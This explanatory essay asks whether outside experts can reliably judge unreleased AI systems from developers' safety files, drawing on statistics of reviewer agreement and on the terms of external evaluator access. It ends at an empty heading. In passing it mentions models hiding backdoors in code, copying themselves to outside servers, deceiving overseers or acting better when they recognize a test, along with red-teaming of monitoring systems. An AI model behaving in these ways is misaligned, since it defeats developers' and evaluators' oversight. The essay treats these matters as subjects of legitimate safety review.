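# Can outside experts reliably judge an unreleased AI system from its documents?

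## What reviewers are asked to judge, and what makes a judgment reliable

An outside reviewer is a person or body that judges an AI system but does not work for its developer. Regulators decide whether a system is too dangerous to release, independent evaluators check the developer's claims about it, and funders decide whether a design deserves money. Very often, reviewers cannot use the system themselves. They work from its safety file, which is all the documents the developer gives them about the system's design, tests, risks and safeguards. The file includes a risk report, in which the developer argues how large a stated risk is. Document review means judging a system from its safety file without testing it.

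Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives an idea of what reviewers are asked to judge. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff already used heavily and a few customers could try, but that was closed to the general public. Anthropic assessed the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions (roughly, those that go against its developer's intentions), excluding honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

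Suppose a reviewer receives such a report before any release and must say whether "very low" is justified. This is realistic because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased "Model 2", which the company uses heavily and has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

In the April report, Anthropic reasons that the model can only cause harm if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Audits of the model's behavior, checks on its training and experience with earlier models help show whether it would try, while monitoring and security affect whether it would succeed. Anthropic then examines six pathways to harm, such as the model hiding a backdoor in code or copying itself to an outside server. The reviewer has to decide how strongly each piece of evidence supports the argument, which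 is rarely obvious. For example, Anthropic screened its training tasks beforehand for flaws that would reward cheating. The screening caught numerous flaws but missed some, and Anthropic had not measured how effective it was. Careful readers will disagree about whether this shows a developer that keeps watch and reports honestly or a gap in the argument.

A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but find the argument for it unconvincing. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepted a "very low" rating but found the developer's evidence inadequate to establish it.

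### Danger and promise

The same experts may have to judge both whether a system is dangerous and whether its design is worth backing, but the two questions need different kinds of answer.

To judge whether a system is dangerous, reviewers compare it with a limit fixed in advance, either a level of risk or a level of some worrying ability. The quality of other systems doesn't affect that limit, so a regulator can clear every system it reviews or none of them. Judging a system's promise means deciding whether its design will work and whether it is better than the alternatives that the same money could buy. A funder with money for three projects will usually fund three, even in a year of weak proposals.

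*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) makes a similar distinction, for job applicants, grant proposals and manuscripts, between picking the best few candidates and finding those who are satisfactory. Its mathematics for picking the best few doesn't require a definition of "satisfactory", but judging whether an AI system is dangerous does.

A model can compare favorably with its predecessors and still be more dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned released model to date but rated it riskier than its predecessors because it was more capable and worked with more autonomy. Judging a system's risks is also separate from judging whether its benefits outweigh them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risks one by one, then separately claims that the company's work passes a societal cost-benefit test. A reviewer could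 accept the ratings and reject the cost-benefit claim, or the reverse.

Even reviewers who judge only danger need a reference point. Anthropic distinguishes the "marginal" risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems from the "absolute" risk that the world would face if all developers had similar models and practices. In a reckless industry, one more model could add little risk even though the absolute risk was large. The verdict also depends on where the limit is set. If the limit marks an ability that serves as an early warning, a model may cross it while the risk is still low. METR thought this plausible for Anthropic's July 2026 models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

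### Agreement and predictive validity

Nobody can look up the right answer on the day of the review, but an organizer can ask several reviewers and see whether they agree. Agreement is how far independent reviewers of the same item give the same judgment, and its statistical measure is called reliability. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) quotes Domenic Cicchetti's 1991 definition, which also requires that the reviews be independent and concern the same document.

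Predictive validity is how well judgments match what later happens. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) describes testing it for research grants by comparing reviewers' evaluations with the measured results of completed projects.

People easily mistake agreement among reviewers for validity. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two panels of three reviewers score the danger of four designs from 1 (harmless) to 10 (extremely dangerous). Years later, everyone knows how dangerous each design was.

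| Design | Danger found later | United panel: scores | Average | Divided panel: scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 7, 2, 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 3, 9, 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 10, 5, 9 | 8 |

Reviewers on the united panel never differ by more than two points on a design, but they rank the designs exactly backwards. Perhaps the developer of design A listed every small incident in its safety file, the developer of design D listed none, and all three reviewers took a long list as a sign of danger. Reviewers on the divided panel differ by up to six points, but their averages are right because their errors ran in different directions and canceled out.

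Averaging reviewers' judgments removes only the errors they do not share. This is a particular worry for document review because every reviewer reads the same text, written by the same interested party, so an omission misleads them all in the same direction.

### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items scored, and not from the reviewers or from chance. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the general form as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a panel of reviewers that becomes:

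ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + unwanted variance)

For the divided panel, the squared differences between each of the twelve scores and its design's average add up to 52. Dividing by 8, which is 4 × (3 − 1) for four designs with three scores each, gives an unwanted variance of 6.5. The four averages, 2, 4, 6 and 8, have a variance of 6.67, but this includes a third of the unwanted variance, or 2.17, because each is an average of three scores. Subtracting it leaves 4.5 for the designs themselves. The ICC is 4.5 / (4.5 + 6.5), or 0.41. The same steps for the united panel give 6.33 / 7.33, or 0.86.

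The united panel did very well by common standards. Liljequist and colleagues note that researchers often regard ICC values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, and that the ICC falls below 0.5 when the unwanted variance is larger than the variance of interest. They add that the value a method needs depends on its use. The united panel's ICC is high because the formula counts both real differences between designs and mistakes that all the reviewers share as between-item variance.

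Low reliability does still set a ceiling on validity. Bartoš and Martinková model each score as the item's true quality plus random error. In that model the correlation between scores and true quality is at most the square root of the reliability, which for a single member of the divided panel means 0.64. More reviewers raise the ceiling. By the standard formula that they use, the average of three such reviewers has a reliability of about 0.68, which allows a correlation of 0.82 over a long run of designs. (The perfect match in the table is a convenience of inventing one's own data.)

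Which version of the ICC to use depends on whether reviewers are judging how dangerous a design is or how promising it is. Suppose a lenient reviewer scores four designs 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a severe one scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10. They rank the designs identically, so the ICC for consistency is a perfect 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.60, because it counts the constant three-point gap as unwanted variance. A funder who wants the best design can ignore that gap, provided both reviewers score every proposal. The gap does matter to a regulator who stops every design scoring 6 or more, because the lenient reviewer would stop one design and the severe reviewer would stop three.

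### Range restriction

Range restriction is the weakening of a measured relationship when the data cover only a narrow range of cases. A funder faces this problem when it checks its reviewers' scores against results, because it has results only for the proposals it funded, all of which scored well.

The range of quality among the designs also affects agreement. If the extreme designs A and D are removed from the table, the divided panel's ICC for B and C is slightly below zero, which analysts would normally report as zero. The reviewers and their scores haven't changed, but B and C are too alike for their difference to be distinguished from the noise. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a teaching tool that demonstrates this effect for grant proposals, where reliability can be sufficient over the full range of quality but zero in a subset of similar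 quality.

If every reviewer rates every system "very low", they agree completely, but the ICC can't be calculated because the ratings don't vary. Their ratings also don't show whether they would recognize a dangerous system.

### Calibration and the two errors

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated reviewer gives each of fifty systems a 10% chance of a serious incident within a year, about five of them will have one.

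Words such as "very low" are hard to check in this way. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. The summary gives no probabilities for these ratings. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year, it raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Readers can't tell from these words how much Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose.

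Numerical risk estimates would help, but less so when the event is rare. Suppose a reviewer gives each of a hundred systems a 1 in 1,000 risk of an incident, and no incidents occur. That result fits the forecast, but there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no incidents if the true risk were five times as high.

Someone eventually has to turn the scores or probabilities into a yes or a no, and that decision can be wrong in two ways. Reviewers make a false clearance when they judge a dangerous system safe enough to release. For example, they accept that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and after the release it does. They raise a false alarm when they judge a safe system too dangerous to release, such as a harmless medical model that patients then go without. If the limit in the invented table is 5, the united panel wrongly clears C and D and wrongly stops A and B. The first member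 of the divided panel, deciding alone, would wrongly clear C and wrongly stop B, though the panel's average gets all four right.

Funders make corresponding errors, but a fixed budget makes the two kinds equal in number. If a funder backs three proposals out of ten and one of the three is not among the best three, then exactly one of the best three goes unfunded. In Bartoš and Martinková's terms, a third of the selected proposals are mistakes, and so is one in seven of the rejected ones. A regulator has no fixed number of approvals to give, so it can reduce false clearances by requiring a lower score before release, but this will cause more false alarms.

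A false clearance is also easier to discover than a mistaken decision to withhold a system, because the harm it causes may reveal it. Reviewers have little chance to learn that a system was safe if it is never released. Gallo and Glisson describe the same problem with grants, where few data connect rejected proposals with any research the applicants managed to do anyway.

### Why the evidence comes from grants and engineering

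Measuring agreement requires many items that several people have judged independently. Measuring predictive validity also requires knowing what happened afterward. Reviews of AI risk reports provide few such items and hardly any outcomes. Anthropic published its first report under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk, only in February 2026, and planned a new one every three to six months. The catastrophes in question have not happened, so there is no record of which reviewers correctly predicted them.

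Grant review and engineering risk analysis provide more evidence, because early judgments can be compared with later results. Funding agencies collect scores on large numbers of proposals before the research is done, and the funded projects later yield papers, patents or neither. Engineers estimate from drawings how a plant or machine might fail, and some of these then run for decades, with their failures recorded. Grant review is more relevant to judging an AI system's promise and engineering to judging its danger, although AI safety files differ from grant proposals in ways that limit the comparison.

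Bartoš and Martinková point out that selection often lacks a "gold standard" of success, either because success lies too far in the future or because people cannot agree on what it is. Researchers then often measure reliability instead, which requires only the scores.

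## Establishing what the reviewers will be shown

An organizer has to settle what reviewers will see before asking whether they judge well, and the law guarantees them little access. Some laws bar a developer from selling a system without an outsider's approval. Others require an auditor to check whether the developer follows certain rules and report the result. Most only require the developer to publish part of its safety file or send it to an authority.

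| Law | Outsider's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Approves | From August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | None before sale, except for some biometric systems | From December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Receives the file and can test the model | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
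| California's SB 53 | Receives | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Receives | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits every year | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. The maker must write technical documentation on the system's design, data, testing and risk management, and show it to the authorities on request. For most of the listed uses, the maker assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale.

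AI in a medical device must pass review by a notified body, which is an organization, often a private company, that a government has designated to certify products. Notified bodies have sometimes certified dangerous medical devices. Some biometric systems also need this review, unless the maker has followed official EU technical standards. In those cases the notified body can demand the training data and, as a last resort, the trained model. Under the 2024 text, these rules would have applied from August 2026 and August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to the dates in the table.

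Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which don't need anyone's approval. Their developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a model report, much like a risk report, by the time they put one of their most powerful models on the EU market. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office can ask questions, test the model and, in serious cases, have it withdrawn. Oddly, a hiring tool has to go through a formal assessment, even if only by its own maker, while a model that might help someone build a weapon does not. A company may never have to send a report on a model it only uses internally, like Anthropic's "Model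 2".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use of their models. They must also publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details but should describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. New York's law is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

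Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, and it is the first in the country to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit isn't tied to any particular release, so a developer could train and release several models between audits.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models. None of them is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

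The British government's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to a ministerial answer of December 3 in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But developers can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Brendan Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September.

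### Levels of access

Because the law requires so little, most of what reviewers see depends on what the developer will agree to.

At a minimum, reviewers see the developer's public documents. They can use these to check whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence it chose to publish, whether its reports contradict each other, and whether its argument overlooks some way the system could cause harm. They can't tell from these documents what the developer left out.

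Reviewers can learn more from unredacted documents than from the public versions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just short of double, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than double. Both versions are compatible with the same facts but give quite different impressions. A reviewer with both can also judge whether the redactions are fair. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, using four criteria. For the February 2026 risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on a draft of Anthropic's own internal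 review.

Even a complete document contains only what the developer thought to include, so reviewers should next ask to question staff. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for the February review. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. By asking questions, a reviewer can learn how someone arrived at a number, or which tests the developer ran and didn't report, though the answers still come from the developer.

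Reviewers who have access to the model no longer depend on the developer's choice of tests. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outsiders tested GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and laboratory planning, and for whether it would deceive its overseers. How much reviewers can see while using the model also matters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models along with the raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts. Reviewers can look there for signs that a model meant to cheat, which its final answer might not show.

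Tests of a finished model still miss a lot. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, describes three gaps. A model can do damage inside the company developing it long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by querying the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it normally would.

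Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the classic case for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, outsiders auditing the leading models mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could only send queries and read the replies. The researchers argued that "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal activity would let auditors mount stronger attacks, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and study how it reaches its answers. "Outside-the-box" access to training data, code and internal test results would let them examine how the developer had built it.

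A few reviewers now get much of this. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR can sample checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. It can also see transcripts of the model's behavior in that run and records from the system that monitors for misbehavior. A reviewer can use these to check when a bad behavior first appeared, whether training rewarded it and whether the developer's tests missed it. Reviewers can also test the safeguards themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

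At all these levels, reviewers have to know what to ask for, but someone with employee-like access can come across a message raising a concern or an abandoned test that nobody mentioned. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects evaluators with this access to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The last is almost impossible from outside, because a safety file records what a company intends to do but may not record whether its staff do it.

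Employee-like access doesn't make a review thorough by itself. In a METR assessment at Anthropic from August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had far more staff than they could interview. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that reviewers' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

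These levels are only roughly ordered. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can study the models' internals without seeing a private document or speaking to the company's staff. METR has evaluated DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside reviewers into their offices in the autumn of 2026, but on different terms. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team's six members have company computers and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and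 narrower rights to publish.

A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four assessors, each with a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice if they did.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in the large training run described above. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two sides have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
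- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on site studying how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception, as explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is analyzing OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that the pilot looks much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fall short of the promise, and thought Goodfire's part resembled contract work. A defined task has the advantage that a small team can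 finish it, but METR's task excludes any problem in a different training run, however serious.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both have confidential material removed from outside reviewers' reports. If Anthropic does this, METR may disclose it and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can then explain how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits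 "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

OpenAI can also request delays in publication. Anthropic doesn't seem to have delayed METR's October assessment for long, since it was published a week after METR's staff finished their work there.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and OpenAI's four assessors also publish independently. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. This restriction could matter a good deal, because a worried employee may be the only source for the most important facts, and OpenAI could then keep Apollo from publishing them.

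These terms are still better than those of a few months before. In METR's spring 2026 exercise, any of the four developers could have withdrawn without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its private information. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Reviewers who need a developer's goodwill to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and wider access could make them more dependent on that goodwill.

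### Security and trade secrets

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Both reasons also apply, less strongly, to letting reviewers see it. Every additional person with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. In an earlier post, METR (2026) described sorting its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

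Having reviewers work in the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, reduces the risk further because they don't need to take copies away. Casper and colleagues had already proposed combining technical, physical and legal safeguards in 2024. Security is therefore a good reason to control how reviewers get access, but a weak reason to refuse access to a small, vetted team.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the dispute is mostly about who may see the evidence after the reviewers. In late November 2026, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's October assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White wrote that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other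 AI developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

This is partly a safety argument, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for AI development to slow down and publishing the company's methods could speed it up. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic could keep the material from competitors and still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11 and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. His distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is sound, and Anthropic had already relied on it when it gave METR access. A parliamentary committee may be more likely to leak than six people working on company computers, but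 Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the report without keeping a copy.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that even trusted reviewers with excellent access are not enough. Auditing works when there are clear claims and settled methods for checking them. Neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI, so a reviewer's verdict depends on judgment that nobody else can examine. In her view, the evidence has to be public before anyone can develop proper standards.

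METR's experience supports Cotra's argument. Much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it. One honest reader is enough unless the evidence is ambiguous, in which case it matters whether a second team would reach the same conclusion. Nobody can measure that agreement when only one team has seen the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to show the unredacted file to at least two teams that don't confer.

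### What to request before accepting a review

As Anthropic acknowledged in September, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Reviewers have to negotiate their own terms, and they have the most leverage before they agree to take part. If the developer refuses something important, the reviewer can narrow the question. "Does the published argument support its conclusion?" is answerable from public documents, while "Is this system safe?" usually isn't. A reviewer should ask for:

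- **The question in writing**, with the risk, the limit that counts as too dangerous, the decision that depends on the answer, and whether the developer can go ahead before the review is finished.
- **The exact version of the system**, a list of who is already using it, and notice of any change during the review.
- **An index of the whole safety file**, including relevant documents that the developer is withholding and any internal reviews that disagreed with its conclusion.
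- **The unredacted risk report**, with a reason for each passage that the public won't see.
- **Private conversations with the staff who ran the tests**, and a rule agreed in advance for using what they say.
- **The model itself**, with its reasoning visible and, if the question concerns dangerous abilities, a version without the usual safeguards.
- **Training and monitoring records**, including results of tests that the developer ran but left out of its report.
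- **The right to publish without approval**, with a fixed limit on any delay.
- **The right to disclose** what the developer redacted or refused, how this affected the conclusions, and whether either side ended the review early.
- **A public statement of payments and other ties**, including free use of the developer's models. METR takes no payment for its assessments but does accept free use of models.

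## Measuring whether reviewers agree

Research funders in Norway have supplied some of the best data on how much reviewers agree. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews that 6,014 reviewers wrote for four funders between 2013 and 2024, covering 28,573 grant applications. All reviewers scored applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). The researchers settled their questions and methods before analyzing the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. They removed incomplete records and applications with too few comparable reviews, which left 89,284 reviews.

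Single reviews were not very reliable. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder, so less than a third of the variation in scores came from differences between applications. Applications had 3.5 to 4.7 reviews on average, and averaging their scores raised the ICC to between 0.50 and 0.65. None of the funders reached 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

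The reviewers' scores were quite close together, typically 0.57 points from the average for the application. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam, a health charity, were the closest, at 0.54 points, but had the lowest ICC because their applications all received similar scores, an effect called range restriction. Reviewers for the Kavli Trust were almost twice as far apart, at 1.00 points, but had a higher ICC of 0.26 because their scores covered a wider range.

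Close scores can be weaker evidence of reliable judgment than they seem. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals for EU research funding, but thought this might partly reflect the proposals' uniformly high quality.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Psychologists call unwanted variation in judgments noise. Hesselberg and colleagues use a scheme by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that divides it according to its source:

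- Level noise arises because some reviewers are more lenient than others about everything they read.
- Pattern noise arises because reviewers react differently to particular cases. One might be unusually hard on safety files with weak evidence about monitoring, and another on files with weak security.
- Occasion noise is the variation in the scores that one reviewer would give the same file on different days.

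Level noise is the easiest kind to correct, because an organizer who knows that a reviewer usually scores a point too high can subtract a point. But when the researchers adjusted every Norwegian score for its reviewer's usual leniency or severity, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

They also examined why some scores were further from the group's average than others. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of this variation. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, since some applications divide reviewers more than others do. Differences between funders accounted for 17.0%, but nearly all of this disappeared without the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers. Most of the rest, 55.2% of the total, was residual variation that none of these factors explained. It includes reviewers' individual reactions to particular applications as well as occasion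 noise. (These are shares of the variation in disagreement, whereas the ICC is a share of the variation in scores.)

Replacing a few eccentric reviewers would therefore have helped little. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured review forms would help more, but still only modestly.

Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than others, after the analysis adjusted for how thorough the reviews were. The effect was small, at less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, but the researchers had predicted that these reviewers would disagree less. Experts may notice more debatable points of method, or funders may have sent them the most complicated applications.

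### How many reviewers are enough

If an organizer knows the ICC for a single reviewer, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several reviewers:

Reliability of n reviewers = (n × ICC) / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With a single-reviewer ICC of 0.20, three reviewers reach 0.60 / 1.40, or 0.43. Twelve reviewers reach 2.40 / 3.20, or 0.75.

The formula works because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the differences between files unchanged. An ICC of 0.20 means the scores contain four units of noise variance for every unit of variance between files. Averaging three reviewers' scores cuts the noise variance to 4 / 3, or 1.33, so the ICC of the average is 1 / (1 + 1.33), or 0.43. Averaging twelve reviewers' scores cuts it to 0.33, which raises the ICC to 1 / (1 + 0.33), or 0.75. Each additional reviewer helps less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take 36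 reviewers.

| ICC for one reviewer | Average of 3 | Average of 6 | Average of 12 | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 35 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 6 |

By the same calculation, the Norwegian funders would have needed between eight and fourteen reviewers for each application to reach 0.75.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. In the model that Bartoš and Martinková use, reviewers' errors are independent, average to zero and have the same variance. The extra reviewers also have to be as good as the original ones, which may not be true if a review body starts with the three best-qualified people and then has to find nine more.

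Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy in document review because all the reviewers read the same text. Suppose the single-reviewer ICC is 0.20, but half of the variance between files comes from mistakes all the reviewers share. The formula still gives twelve reviewers a reliability of 0.75, but only half of that, about 0.38, reflects real differences in danger. With a thousand reviewers, the reliability would be almost 1, but still only about half of it would reflect real differences.

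Bartoš and Martinková simulated a similar problem when estimating how often reviewers would select the best applicants. When they reversed the ratings of a tenth of the applicants, their method overestimated the reviewers' success. Adding more ratings per applicant reduced the errors from other departures from the model, but not this overestimate.

### When agreement falls to zero

The most discouraging result comes from Pier and colleagues (2018), who recreated the grant review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The estimated ICC was zero, meaning no agreement, and the written comments agreed no better than the scores. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they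 turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Reviewers of an AI safety file could easily have the same problem. They might all notice that a developer never measured how well its screening worked, but disagree about whether to deduct one point or four.

But the NIH had funded all 25 applications, on the first or second attempt. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that near-zero values are to be expected when reviewers compare only strong proposals. They analyzed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found an ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. For 72 applications to another program, reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. In both sets, the estimate fell to about zero when they removed roughly the worst 30% of applications. They also showed that with only two or three reviewers per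 proposal, the usual statistical methods can estimate exactly zero when the true value is higher.

This reply is mostly right, but the demonstration probably exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to pick the top proposals and to measure agreement about them. Picking proposals with similar average scores automatically removes most of the variation between those averages. In the 2018 experiment, the NIH's own reviewers had chosen the applications, and different people scored them. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, and three earlier reviewers pick the best 18% of applications, the ICC for a new reviewer falls from 0.34 to about 0.2. The 95% confidence interval from the 2018 data was 0 to 0.14. Range restriction therefore explains much of the poor agreement, but perhaps not all of it. The NIH's reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, but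 may be very poor at telling which of the good ones are excellent.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a somewhat wider range of quality. They had 412 scientists each score three of 48 NIH proposals, which gave every proposal about 26 reviews. The NIH had funded half of the proposals right away, and the other half were rejected early versions of proposals that it funded after revision, so the range was still narrow. They estimated that three reviewers would reach a reliability of 0.2 and twelve would reach 0.5, which implies an ICC of only about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

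Reviewers in that experiment agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. Forscher and colleagues point out that such a shortcut can be reliable without being valid. Reviewers of a safety file could agree closely by relying on the developer's reputation and would learn little about the system.

### From scores to decisions

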